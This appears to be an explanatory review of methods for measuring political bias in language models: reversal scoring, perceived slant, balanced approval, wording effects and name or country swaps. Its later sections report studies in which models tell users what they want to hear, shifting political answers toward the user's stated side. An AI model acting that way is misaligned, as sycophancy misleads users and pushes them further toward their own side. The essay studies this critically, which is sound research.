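Under Hall's alternative definition, a response is biased to the extent that readers see it as favouring one side. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes the study that Hall ran with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 people in the United States rate the slant of the answers.

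On 18 of the 30 questions, people perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker left-wing slant in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Elon Musk's company xAI had the second strongest, even though it advertises its models as unbiased. The average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were not statistically distinguishable from neutral.

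Democrats' agreement that the answers leaned left is important because partisan suspicion is a poor explanation for it. People with strong views tend to see even balanced coverage as hostile to their own side, which psychologists call the *hostile media effect*. If the ratings measured only this effect, Democrats would have seen a right-wing slant.

The researchers repeated the exercise with newer models in late summer 2025. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that raters found every major model except Gemini noticeably left-leaning, and that they rated Grok the most left-leaning. Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models for which Hall gives separate figures. Supporters of both parties and independents gave much higher marks for quality to answers that people rated as unslanted. Each party's supporters rated answers slanted towards their own side more highly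 than other people did, but still below unslanted ones.

Readers can also react to what an answer leaves out. Asked whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty, an Alibaba model replied that abolishing it "promotes fairness". It did not mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter crime, and raters saw the answer as left-leaning. The question names both options, so there is no one-sided statement to reverse. A tester could still ask the model whether it agrees with a statement for abolition and one against it, but this would measure the model's stance, not what its answer left out.

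This standard relies on people's judgments, which can be wrong. According to Harrison, Hall worries that readers may find a false answer neutral and a true one slanted, and thinks that on some matters of fact or principle, accuracy should take priority over seeming neutral. Hall also worries that a neutral tone can favour the status quo. Readers who see one answer at a time also cannot tell whether the model would have treated the other side equally well.

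Developers can rerun an automated test whenever they change a model, but Hall considers it too expensive to survey thousands of people regularly.

### Bias as unequal approval

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask people on each side of an issue whether they approve of an answer, rather than which side it favours. They define a neutral answer as one that both sides approve of as much as possible and to the same degree, which they call *maximum equal approval*. One reason they ask about approval is that a model that refuses every political question has no slant for readers to perceive, but few people would find it useful.

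The definition has two steps. The first discards any answer that is worse than some alternative for one side and no better for the other. The answers that remain form what economists call the *Pareto frontier*, on which nobody can please one side more without pleasing the other less. The second step picks the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval:

*gap = |approval from side 1 − approval from side 2|*

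The order of the steps is essential. If the smallest gap were enough, an answer that everyone hated equally would be ideal.

Stray and colleagues applied the definition to 20 disputed American policies, including abortion, gun control, a carbon tax and school vouchers. For each policy, they collected ten questions that ranged from strongly in favour to strongly against, almost all adapted from Reddit posts. Five models answered all 200 questions in their default manner. GPT-5.4 also answered each question in three other ways: from supporters' viewpoint, from opponents' viewpoint, and in a "balanced" format with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs.

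The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person gave an opinion on four of the issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They gave each answer seven ratings, for a total of 208,152. The approval score converts a five-point scale into numbers from 0 (strongly disapprove) to 1 (strongly approve), so 0.5 means indifference and 0.75 means ordinary approval, not that 75% of people approve.

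| Response | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side | Issues on which it came closest to maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, liberal viewpoint | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
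| GPT-5.4, conservative viewpoint | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

By default, four of the five models pleased the liberal side more, and GPT-5.4 had the largest gap. Grok's average gap was as small as the balanced format's, but both sides liked its answers less. On 19 of the 20 issues, some other response was better than Grok's for one side and at least as good for the other.

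Grok's small gap is also an average of larger gaps that cancel out. Its answers appealed more to liberals on abortion, affirmative action and a universal basic income, and more to conservatives on deportation, transgender athletes and taxes on the wealthy. Faulborn and colleagues' formula can hide opposing leanings in the same way when it adds up stances across issues. Stray and colleagues avoid this by applying their definition to each issue separately. On some issues, such as school vouchers, most of the models' default answers appealed more to conservatives.

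The most encouraging result is that each side's approval was, on average, only about 0.06 lower for the balanced answer than for one written entirely from that side's viewpoint. On every issue, at least one response scored above 0.60 with both sides. Approval fell much more on a few topics. Among opponents of legal abortion, it fell by 26 points, which Stray and colleagues attribute to people's dislike of seeing the other side included at all. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

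The reversal definition doesn't separate good ways of treating both sides alike from bad ones. A model that agrees with everyone, one that refuses everyone and one that explains both positions well could all get a total of zero, but only the last is likely to do well on balanced approval. Balanced approval also needs no left–right scale. Participants' opinions on the death penalty and labour unions had little to do with whether they were liberal or conservative on other issues, so a researcher who labels such statements "left" or "right" may be placing them on the wrong axis.

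Stray and colleagues justify equal approval by the purpose they see in neutrality. A mediator has to keep the trust of both sides, and they would rather have one source of information that everyone trusts than a separate source for each camp. The sides count equally even if one is much smaller, which protects unpopular minorities. Critics of formal equality reply that treating unequal groups alike preserves the existing balance of power. Stray and colleagues take this objection seriously, but they argue that people often dispute which side has more power, and that openly favouring one side would drive the other away.

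People can still approve of an answer that is false. Stray and colleagues chose questions about values partly to avoid this problem, and they expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side. They have not yet tested whether this pushes models towards accuracy. It might not if both sides share a false belief, or if the evidence strongly favours one side.

Someone must also decide which positions count as sides. The researchers suggest grouping people by their opinions and including a position if enough people hold it, regardless of how good the arguments for it are. If an answer has room for four positions, any quarter of the population that shares a position would have it included. This brings back the problem of choosing a population, since a position with millions of supporters in one country may have almost none in another.

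### The definitions compared

The table sets these four approaches, with balanced approval in a row of its own, beside the three that use reversal.

| Definition | Standard of comparison | What the tester varies | What counts as unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal definition | The model's response to the political opposite | The side a statement takes | No systematic difference between the two sides |
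| Reliable positions (Ceron and colleagues) | The model's answers to other versions of the same statement | Wording, order of options and direction | No reliable preference on any policy |
| Mirrored requests | The model's work for the other side | The side the user wants help with | Equal help and a similar tone for both sides |
| Place on a map | The zero point of a test, or the average politician | The issue | A position at or near the centre |
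| Distance from a population | The survey answers or votes of a chosen population | The issue | Answers that match the population's |
| Partisan conduct | OpenAI's five axes | The issue, and the user's slant and emotional tone | No partisan conduct, whatever the user's slant |
| Perceived slant | The judgement of readers from both parties | The issue | Readers, on average, see no slant |
| Balanced approval | The approval of people on each side of an issue | The issue, the user's slant and the style of answer | The highest approval that both sides give equally |

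## Whether a reversed statement is a true opposite

Under the reversal definition, a difference between the answers to a statement and its reversal counts as political. This is fair only if political direction is the only difference between the statements that could affect the answers. Faulborn and colleagues did not require GPT-4's political opposites to meet this condition.

### The strong-leader pair

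In the strong-leader example, the original statement is that it is good to have a leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections. GPT-4's opposite is that it is crucial to have a democratic leader who works cohesively with parliament and answers to voters. A reasonable person could give almost any pair of answers to these two statements.

| Original | Political opposite | Who might answer this way |
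|---|---|---|
| Agree | Disagree | Someone who wants a ruler free of parliamentary control |
| Disagree | Agree | Most supporters of parliamentary democracy |
| Disagree | Disagree | A democrat who wants parliament to confront the leader, not to work "cohesively" with them |
| Agree | Agree | Someone who sees advantages in a strong leader but thinks accountability matters more |

It is hard to agree with both statements, since a leader can't ignore elections and also answer to voters through them. A person could just about do so consistently, because "good" is much weaker than "crucial", and something can have good points even if it rules out something more important.

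Disagreeing with both statements is easier to defend. The reversed statement requires a leader to be democratic, work cohesively with parliament and be accountable through elections, so anyone who objects to one of these conditions has a reason to reject the whole sentence. A strict negation would only deny that having a leader with no need for parliament and elections is good.

A democrat who rejects the original statement and its rewording but accepts the opposite gets −1 on this item, the strongest possible opposition to the original. A democrat who rejects all three gets −1/3, because disagreeing with the opposite counts as agreeing with the original. The second democrat is therefore scored as only a third as opposed as the first, though both may be equally hostile to strongmen.

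Loose opposites mostly pull scores towards zero, which makes a partisan model look more moderate. They can also make a model appear to lean left or right if they are looser or more appealing on one side. For example, if GPT-4 phrased its left-wing opposites more attractively than its right-wing ones, the tested models would agree with the left-wing opposites more often and appear further left than they are.

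### Two welfare statements that a person can hold together

GPT-3.5 agreed with two welfare statements, one that people who refuse work should not expect society's support and the other that government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone. The statements come from different questionnaires, and neither is a reversal of the other. Faulborn and colleagues describe the model's answers as opposite responses caused by framing.

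But the statements don't contradict each other. One is about people who turn down work, and the other is about the government's responsibilities in general. Someone who wants generous benefits, on condition that recipients look for work, can agree with both. GPT-3.5's reasons fit this position. It wrote that people should take the opportunities available to them, and that governments should address poverty and healthcare. Someone could also reject both, for instance if they think people who refuse work still deserve help, but from families and charities instead of the state.

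The formula counts one answer as right-wing and the other as left-wing, so they offset each other. The combined result is a fair summary of someone who favours generous but conditional welfare, but it isn't evidence that framing changed the model's view. To test that, a researcher would have to keep the claim fixed, for example by asking whether people who refuse work *should* be able to expect society's support.

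Sagimbayeva, Bahçeci and Weber (2025), in *Misleading through Inconsistency*, distinguish three ways in which political statements can conflict. In a *surface contradiction*, the wording alone shows that both cannot be true. In a *factual inconsistency*, knowledge of the world counts against holding both. For example, a party might promise extensive benefits and lower taxes for all, although it could borrow the money. In a *value inconsistency*, the conflict is only between the values the statements express, as when someone calls the family the foundation of society but wants parents to pay for daycare. The two welfare statements are a value inconsistency at most.

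People often disagree about whether two statements conflict and, if so, what kind of conflict it is. Sagimbayeva and colleagues had at least five people label each of 698 pairs of statements, most of them based on German and Swiss voting advice applications. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Counting all three kinds of conflict as one category did not improve agreement, which was then 0.51. For about 16% of the pairs, two or more labels tied for the most votes.

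The researchers had deliberately included many subtle cases, so people would probably agree more often about GPT-4's reversals. But only one person checked them, and another reader might have accepted a different set. In this study, language models detected inconsistencies about as well as people did, so researchers could at least use several models to flag pairs in which both statements might be true.

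### "Forbid" and "not allow"

Even when two questions seem to be exact opposites, people may not answer them that way. In 1941, Donald Rugg published an experiment in which half the respondents were asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. Frankovic reports in *Forbid Or Allow?* that 75% of the first group would "not allow" the speeches, but only 54% of the second would "forbid" them.

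*Investigating Variation in Replicability* gives Rugg's figures as 62% and 46%. These lower numbers probably include people with no opinion in the total, because excluding 17% of one group and 15% of the other would raise them to 75% and 54%. The gap is large either way. If everyone had answered both questions, and neither answer had influenced the other, at least 21% of those with an opinion would have said "no" to both.

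If the two questions are scored as a reversed pair, the "allow" question gives 25% agreement minus 75% disagreement, or −0.50. The "forbid" question, with its labels swapped, gives 46% minus 54%, or −0.08. The same public therefore looks either firmly opposed to these speeches or almost evenly divided, depending on the verb. The average is −0.29, but the data don't show that this is the public's true position.

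Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "forbid" makes "the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent". People who mildly dislike such speeches may be unwilling either to permit them or to support a ban. This fits the finding of *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010) that people are more likely to answer "no" than "yes" to questions that use "forbid".

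The choice of "forbid" or "allow" may even affect how people form an opinion. In three experiments with 655 participants, *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* presented arguments for and against practices such as euthanasia and barbecuing in public places. People considering whether to forbid a practice moved further from their initial view than people considering whether to allow it.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found the same asymmetry in the 1970s. *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) reports that it held up in 36 samples from ten countries. The size of the effect varies a lot by topic. In an American survey from 1989, 19% wanted the law to forbid marriages between black and white people, while 32% did not want the law to allow them. In another experiment that year, about a speech by an "admitted communist", the figures were 34% and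 35%. Frankovic regards double-digit gaps as the exception.

Schuman and Presser also tested the effect of a single politically attractive word. In 1974, 65.8% of Americans said that someone who opposed all churches and religion should be allowed to speak in their community. When the question was whether the person should be allowed "the freedom to speak", 71.7% said yes. Silber and colleagues repeated this experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries. They found the effect in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six. They conclude that the effect appears only where people especially value freedom.

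This problem particularly affects political opposites, because they are meant to use the other side's language. If a model prefers the version that mentions freedom, it may be responding to the word as well as the policy. Unless such effects are equally strong on both sides, they distort the total, as unequal yes-saying does. A strict negation avoids changing the vocabulary, but models often mishandle "not", and even the students in Ceron and colleagues' study did not reverse every answer when a statement was negated.

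### How question wording changes models' answers

Braun's study of legal texts has nine tasks, seven of them in English. Some are mainly about language, such as deciding whether a sentence is a definition. In the neutral wording, the model chose between two labels, such as "valid" and "void" for a clause. In the other wordings, Braun asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed that it was valid.

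The table shows how often each model rejected the first label, for instance by treating a clause as void. It covers the 3,394 English questions. If wording made no difference, the numbers in each row would be the same.

| Model | Neutral choice | "No" to "Is it valid?" | "No" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 41% | 33% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 62% | 58% | 78% |
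| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 29% | 25% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 63% | 62% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 58% | 57% |

Braun's conclusion that the models favour the word "no" regardless of its meaning depends on the "Do you disagree?" wording. Braun reports that this wording increased "no" answers by 6% to 292% in four of the models, but the comparison is questionable. It uses the neutral answers that *rejected* the label as the baseline, although saying "no" to "Do you disagree?" means *accepting* it. GPT-4o said "no" 1,476 times, compared with 1,265 neutral rejections and 2,129 neutral acceptances. If the wording had made no difference, it would have said "no" 2,129 times. All five models said "no" to "Do you disagree?" less often than they accepted the label in their neutral answers.

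In Braun's counts, all three rewordings made every model more likely to reject the label, whether that required a "no" or a "yes", so the counts don't establish a general preference for the word "no". This may be partly because the neutral question always listed the same label first. A model that tends to pick the first option would accept that label more often in the neutral wording than in the others.

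For political tests, the size of the effect matters more than its cause. Mistral Small's rejections rose from 20% to 62% on the same legal texts. But Braun used only one prompt for each wording, and in German the plain question raised Mistral Small's "no" answers by 220% while lowering GPT-4o's by 24%. A researcher who changes a question's form while reversing its politics could easily mistake such an effect for a political lean.

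### Reversals from a second model

Faulborn and colleagues recognised a related risk in having GPT-4 write the test, since it was also one of the models they tested. They had Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, write new rewordings and opposites, checked them by hand and reran the analysis. For the nine models with published results, the new opposites changed the bias score by 0.01 to 0.09 on a scale from −1 to +1, and the new plain rewordings changed it by up to 0.15. The average change was about 0.06 in both cases.

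Faulborn and colleagues call these differences negligible. That is reasonable for a model halfway to the far left, but less so for one near the centre, where a change of 0.06 could be as large as the lean. Changing who wrote the opposites affected the results no more than changing who wrote the rewordings, even though an author has much more freedom when reversing a statement than when rephrasing it.

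The check makes it unlikely that GPT-4's style produced the main findings. It doesn't test whether the reversed statements are true opposites, because Llama could have written equally loose ones. A more direct test would compare the scores from political opposites with the scores from strict negations of the same 89 statements, but Faulborn and colleagues did not include negations.

### Swapping only the politician's name

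Other researchers avoid the problem by changing only the person a sentence is about. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from political news. They then asked seven models whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral towards the person named. For example, "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict" should get the same label whoever X is. Across six languages, this produced nearly 25 million answers.

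Their measure of inconsistency is based on *entropy*, which describes how mixed a set of labels is:

*inconsistency = average over all sentences of the entropy of the labels given to different names*

If a sentence gets the same label for all 1,319 names, its entropy is 0. If half the names get "positive" and half get "neutral", its entropy is 1 bit. An even split between all three labels gives the maximum, about 1.58 bits.

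Swapping names can also make a sentence false or misleading. For example, a sentence that mentions "US President Donald Trump" becomes inaccurate if almost any other politician's name replaces Trump's. Elbouanani and colleagues kept only sentences in which a swap would not create a false statement or a grammatical error, and prepared a male and a female version of each.

All seven models were inconsistent in all six languages. On average, they gave more positive labels to politicians from the left, centre-left and centre, and more negative ones to those from the right and far right. The differences were larger in English, French and Spanish than in Arabic, Chinese and Russian, and larger models generally had stronger biases than smaller ones from the same family. The models were mid-sized or small by current standards, so the pattern may differ in newer systems.

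The researchers also replaced each politician with an invented person of the same gender, birth year and country. This reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it, so some of the variation between names is unrelated to a politician's record. The entropy score cannot separate this variation from political bias, so the evidence for a political lean comes from comparing the average labels for politicians of different alignments.

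Some sentences do not become true opposites when their targets are swapped. In *How Stable are LLM Bias Judgments?*, Maab, Hassan and Haider had GPT-4o swap the targets of sentences from American news media. One sentence calls Black Lives Matter a "religious cult" that sets itself against Christianity, as the French Revolution did. The swapped version calls Christianity a religious cult that sets itself against Black Lives Matter, as the French Revolution did. "Religious" is a criticism when applied to a protest movement but a description when applied to Christianity, and the historical comparison no longer makes sense. A model could therefore judge the two sentences differently without favouring either group.

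### Swapping countries, with control pairs

*Poli-Bias* uses stricter pairs, in which two countries trade places as aggressor and target. In one scenario, Russian forces drop a bomb on an apartment building and kill 106 Ukrainian civilians, and in the reversed version Ukrainian forces do the same to Russians. The weapon, death toll, invented town and year are identical. Models are asked to classify the act under international law, rate its severity, defend the aggressor or argue the target's case.

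A grader model compares the two responses on framing, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and responsibility. It scores the inconsistency on each criterion from 0 to 3, for a total of up to 15. The researchers tested seven open models on 16 pairs of countries in conflict or tension and 16 control pairs. Half of the control pairs were fictional countries, and half were real countries with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany.

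They then measured a baseline for how much responses vary when nothing of substance changes. They kept the countries in the same roles and changed only the opening line, from "Consider the following scenario" to "Please consider the following scenario".

| Change to the prompt | Countries in conflict or tension | Control countries |
|---|---|---|
| Opening line reworded | 2.54 | 2.25 |
| Countries swapped | 3.78 | 2.82 |
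| Extra inconsistency from the swap | 1.24 | 0.57 |

Adding "please" alone produced about two-thirds of the 3.78-point inconsistency score for countries in conflict, so the full score can't be taken as evidence of political bias. Part of the remaining 1.24 points may not be political either, since swapping control countries added 0.57 points. Even invented names were not entirely neutral. When the grader found that a model favoured one side in scenarios about the fictional countries Aurelia and Ferrum, that side was Aurelia 76% of the time.

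Control pairs can also change how models compare. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had a higher (worse) score than Qwen3.5-397B on countries in conflict, 4.53 to 4.16, and also on the control countries, 3.75 to 2.43. But the gap between conflict and control countries was 0.78 for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.73 for Qwen, so Qwen's responses depended more on which countries were involved. All seven models scored higher on countries in conflict than on controls.

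These designs rule out the main problem with the strong-leader pair, because no word changes from "good" to "crucial", but they do not guarantee that only the politics changes. A model whose training data covers a real war may accept one version of a scenario as plausible and reject the other as false. The researchers set the scenarios in the future to reduce this problem. When they moved them to 2023, Qwen3.5-397B more often rejected the premise for one country but not the other, and its score rose by 1.19 points. When they instead told the models to treat the stated facts as accurate, the score of the smaller Qwen3.5-122B fell by 1.08 points.

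Because of this closer matching, these tests no longer measure views on policy, since changing a name doesn't turn a case for higher taxes into a case for lower ones. A model might judge politicians of all parties by the same standard and still take the left-wing side on every economic question. It could also be hostile to right-wing politicians while agreeing with many of their policies. Country swaps are even less related to the left–right scale, since favouring Ukraine over Russia is not a position on either of Faulborn and colleagues' two dimensions.

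Researchers who reverse statements could still use the baseline. Faulborn and colleagues already have a plain rewording of every statement, so they could compare how much a model's answers change after a rewording and after a political reversal, but their main score pools the three versions. The comparison would need rewordings that vary in strength as well as vocabulary. In the strong-leader example, GPT-4's plain rewording changes "good" only to "beneficial", so the comparison would not measure the effect of "crucial".

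## Whether a score of zero means a model is unbiased

Even with perfectly matched opposites, the reversal score would be an average, and models that behave very differently can have the same average. A model can score zero because it agrees with everything, never takes a side, answers at random or holds strong views in both directions.

### Different models with the same score

The table applies the formula to four invented models. As in the experiment by Faulborn and colleagues, each model is given every original statement, a rewording of it and its political opposite.

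| Model | Left score | Right score | Total bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agrees or disagrees at random (on average) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left-wing on half the issues, right-wing on the other half | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agrees with everything left-wing, neutral on everything right-wing | +2/3 | −1/3 | −0.5 |

The neutral model adds nothing to the shares of agreement or disagreement. The random model agrees and disagrees equally often. The mixed partisan gets +1 on half the left-worded statements and −1 on the other half, and likewise for the right-worded statements, as long as each half of the issues contains half of the statements of each kind.

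The last model agrees with left-wing statements and stays neutral on right-wing ones. Given a left-worded statement, it agrees with the original and the rewording and is neutral on the opposite, so its left score is 2/3. Given a right-worded statement, it is neutral on the original and the rewording and agrees with the left-wing opposite, which counts as a "disagree", so its right score is −1/3. The total is (−1/3 − 2/3)/2 = −0.5, so the formula does give a nonzero score to a model that is neutral towards only one side.

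Scores other than zero are ambiguous too. A model can get −0.5 by leaning halfway left on every issue, or by taking the left-wing side on three-quarters of the issues and the right-wing side on the rest. The most biased models that Faulborn and colleagues tested were about halfway to the far left, and the total alone doesn't show which pattern they were closer to.

The random model scores exactly zero only on average. If it flips a coin for each of N answers, split equally between the two groups of statements, then:

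*typical error in the total = 1 / √N*

A model that answers each of 89 statements once, at random, will typically score about 0.11 away from zero, so it could easily look slightly partisan. With the 8,010 answers that Faulborn and colleagues collected from each model, the typical error would be about 0.01, so more testing makes a random model look more convincingly unbiased.

### Nine possible pairs of answers

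A researcher can tell most of these cases apart by looking at the answers in pairs before averaging them. If agreement counts as +1, neutrality as 0 and disagreement as −1, the score for one pair is half the difference between the answer to the right-wing version and the answer to the left-wing version.

| | Agrees with the right-wing version | Neutral on the right-wing version | Disagrees with the right-wing version |
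|---|---|---|---|
| **Agrees with the left-wing version** | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| **Neutral on the left-wing version** | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| **Disagrees with the left-wing version** | +1 | +0.5 | 0 |

A pair of statements scores zero in three of the nine cells, where the model accepts both versions, stays neutral on both or rejects both. The total can also be zero because pairs scoring −1 and +1 cancel out. If researchers published the share of pairs in each cell, readers could distinguish these cases. The always-neutral model has every pair in the centre, and the model that agrees with everything has every pair in the top left. The random model has about a quarter of its pairs in each corner. The mixed partisan has half its pairs at −1 and half at +1.

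A model that picks a side at random for each pair and answers both versions accordingly has the same shares as the mixed partisan. Repeating the questions would distinguish them, because the mixed partisan takes the same side on an issue every time. Faulborn and colleagues ran every prompt three times, so a design like theirs already produces the necessary data.

Political scientists have the same difficulty interpreting voters who score in the middle of a left–right scale. Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Moderates*, describe three kinds of people who can score there: real centrists, people who aren't paying attention to the survey, and people with strong views that don't fit the scale. A centrist might oppose both raising the American minimum wage to $20 an hour and lowering it to $5, and so fall in the "rejects both" cell. They used a statistical model to sort people into the three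 groups by their patterns of answers, which required at least 20 policy questions per person. They concluded that many apparent moderates really are centrists.

*Moderates* (Broockman and Lauderdale, 2025), a reply to the paper of the same title, disputes this conclusion. The statistical model places people on the left–right scale anywhere along a line, but it gives everyone with unusual views the same profile. Many people with mixed views fit the line better than that profile, so the method counts them as centrists. In a simulated survey with two policy areas, the method correctly classified people who were left-wing on the first and right-wing on the second, but misclassified people with the reverse combination.

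Even a method built for the purpose may not show what a voter's middling score means. Researchers who study language models have an advantage because they can ask the same model hundreds of questions, many times each.

### Separate economic and cultural scores

Faulborn and colleagues score economic and cultural statements separately, which reveals some biases that cancel out in a single total. Suppose a model takes the right-wing side on every economic statement and the left-wing side on every cultural one, as a libertarian might. If there are equal numbers of each, the total is 0, but the economic score is +1 and the cultural score is −1. Some of the base models they tested had totals near zero but different economic and cultural scores.

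Opposing views can still cancel out within one scale. A model that favours both abortion rights and harsher prison sentences could score zero on the cultural scale. Models that are always neutral, answer at random or agree with everything score zero on both scales.

Faulborn and colleagues suggest dividing the score further, into topics such as the environment or migration. This would reveal more models whose opposing biases cancel out, but splitting 89 statements across ten topics would leave only about nine for each score. One badly reversed statement would then affect its topic's score about ten times as much as it affects the overall score. Repeating the nine statements would reduce random error but would not correct a bad reversal.

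### A model that agrees with whoever is speaking

A *sycophantic* model, which tells every user what they want to hear, is the hardest case for the reversal definition. It has no net lean, yet it pushes each user further towards their own side. OpenAI's rubric counts this as user escalation, but the reversal formula has no term for it.

Researchers can measure it by running the same test twice, once with a left-wing user and once with a right-wing one:

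*net lean = (score with right-wing user + score with left-wing user) / 2*

*accommodation = (score with right-wing user − score with left-wing user) / 2*

A model that always sides with the user's politics scores +1 with right-wing users and −1 with left-wing ones, so its net lean is 0 and its accommodation is 1. A model that is always neutral scores 0 on both measures. A model that always takes the left-wing side has a net lean of −1 and an accommodation of 0.

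An ordinary reversal test doesn't specify a user, so the score of a model that flatters its users depends on who it assumes the user is. If it treats each statement as the user's opinion, it agrees with both the statement and its reversal and scores zero, but if it assumes the user is a progressive academic, it takes the left-wing side throughout and scores −1.

### How far models follow the user

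Törnberg and Schimmel found that real models shift their answers further towards conservative users than towards progressive ones. They tested six models with 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. When the user stated no identity, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. This fell to 14–43% when the user identified as a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the user identified as a progressive Democrat. On a finer measure of distance, the shift towards conservatives was about eight times as large as the shift towards progressives.

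The most likely reason is that the models already leaned left and had little room to move further left. The models that leaned furthest left by default also moved furthest right when a user said they were conservative. If half of a model's users said they were conservative and half said they were progressive, its answers would be closer to Democrats' on at most 68% of the questions, which is lower than any model's default score.

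Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave models a short biography of the user before each question. When the biography stated the user's ideology, every model with enough usable answers shifted its responses towards the user's side. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers to liberals and conservatives ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference.

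Vocabulary can have a similar effect even when users don't state their politics. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Seven open models changed sides in 16.9% of the pairs, and three closed models in 4.2%. The terms describe people differently, so a model may be responding to the description as well as to the user's politics.

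Conversations are closer to ordinary use than single questions are. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with six systems. In each, a scripted user revealed a view through small talk, asked a direct question and then pressed twice for an answer. Two grader models judged whether each reply took a position and scored the positions from 0 to 10. On abortion, 0 meant illegal in all cases and 10 meant legal in all cases.

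GPT-5.5 almost always answered, and its average score ranged from 8.40 for liberal users to 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. The midpoint is 6.6, so the model leaned about 1.6 points towards legal abortion and moved about 1.8 points either way to suit the user. Gemma 4 never took a position. Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2 declined to take a position in 76–92% of their answers, but when they took one, they tended to move towards the user's side.

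If refusals count as 5, the middle of the scale, all the systems except GPT-5.5 look balanced. Timoneda points out that a system could average 5 by always refusing, by giving everyone the same balanced answer, or by agreeing with every user.

A model's average score can hide a change in how it responds to liberal and conservative users. With refusals counted as 5, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72. But when Grok 3 took a position, it tended to follow the user's politics, averaging 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 still followed conservatives, averaging 0.83 with strong conservatives, but it no longer followed liberals, giving strongly liberal users answers between 3.9 and 4.7.

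The evidence is weaker for the systems that rarely answered, because the few users who got an answer may not be typical. When Timoneda filled in the missing answers in the way least favourable to the finding, only GPT-5.5 still clearly followed the user on abortion. All six systems readily followed the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so those that held back on abortion were able to adapt.

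These experiments used invented users who made their politics clear. Real users may reveal less about themselves, so the shifts in ordinary use could be smaller. Neither Timoneda nor Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested whether agreeable answers make people more partisan.

### The defence: a measure of net lean

Defenders of the reversal definition can reply that the flatterer should score zero, because the formula measures a model's net lean across the political spectrum and the flatterer has none. Flattery and evasion are separate faults that need their own measures.

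There is a good case for measuring partisanship and flattery separately, because a developer could not tell from a single score that rose with both which of them to fix. Phan and colleagues score tone and help separately for a similar reason, since a model can do well on tone by hedging everything or on help by adopting the slant of every request. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) measures "perspective sycophancy" separately. Participants read models' explanations of ten political topics and rated how closely these matched their own views, on a scale from 1 to 4.

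Even flattery may need more than one measure. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 450 political dilemmas. They either described the type of voter the user was or had the user state an opinion. They then scored the responses from −10 to +10 and measured the gap between those given to right-wing and left-wing users. Kimi K2.5 had a gap of 15.8 points when given only the type of voter, but −5.2 when given only the opinion, as its responses moved away from the user. Llama 3.3 70B had gaps of 4.6 with the type of voter and 10.3 with the opinion.

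Among the 13 models, those that followed identity most tended to follow opinions least (a rank correlation of −0.76). A test based only on stated opinions would have missed Kimi's tendency to follow identity. But the descriptions of voter types included their usual politics, so the models did not have to guess those politics from demographics alone.

The defence is weaker when people use the score to call a model "unbiased". Faulborn and colleagues describe their base models as "relatively unbiased", although those models gave many unusable answers. "No net lean detected" would be more accurate. A model can also score zero because its slant on abortion offsets an opposite slant on taxes. A user who asks only about abortion still gets slanted answers, so a score for each topic would be more informative than the total.

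Researchers also cannot fully separate net lean from flattery, because the measured lean changes with the apparent user. Törnberg and Schimmel describe a single audit score as a mixture of the model's own disposition, its accommodation to the apparent user, and the balance of the questions. To isolate the lean, researchers have to vary the apparent user, which means measuring flattery as well.

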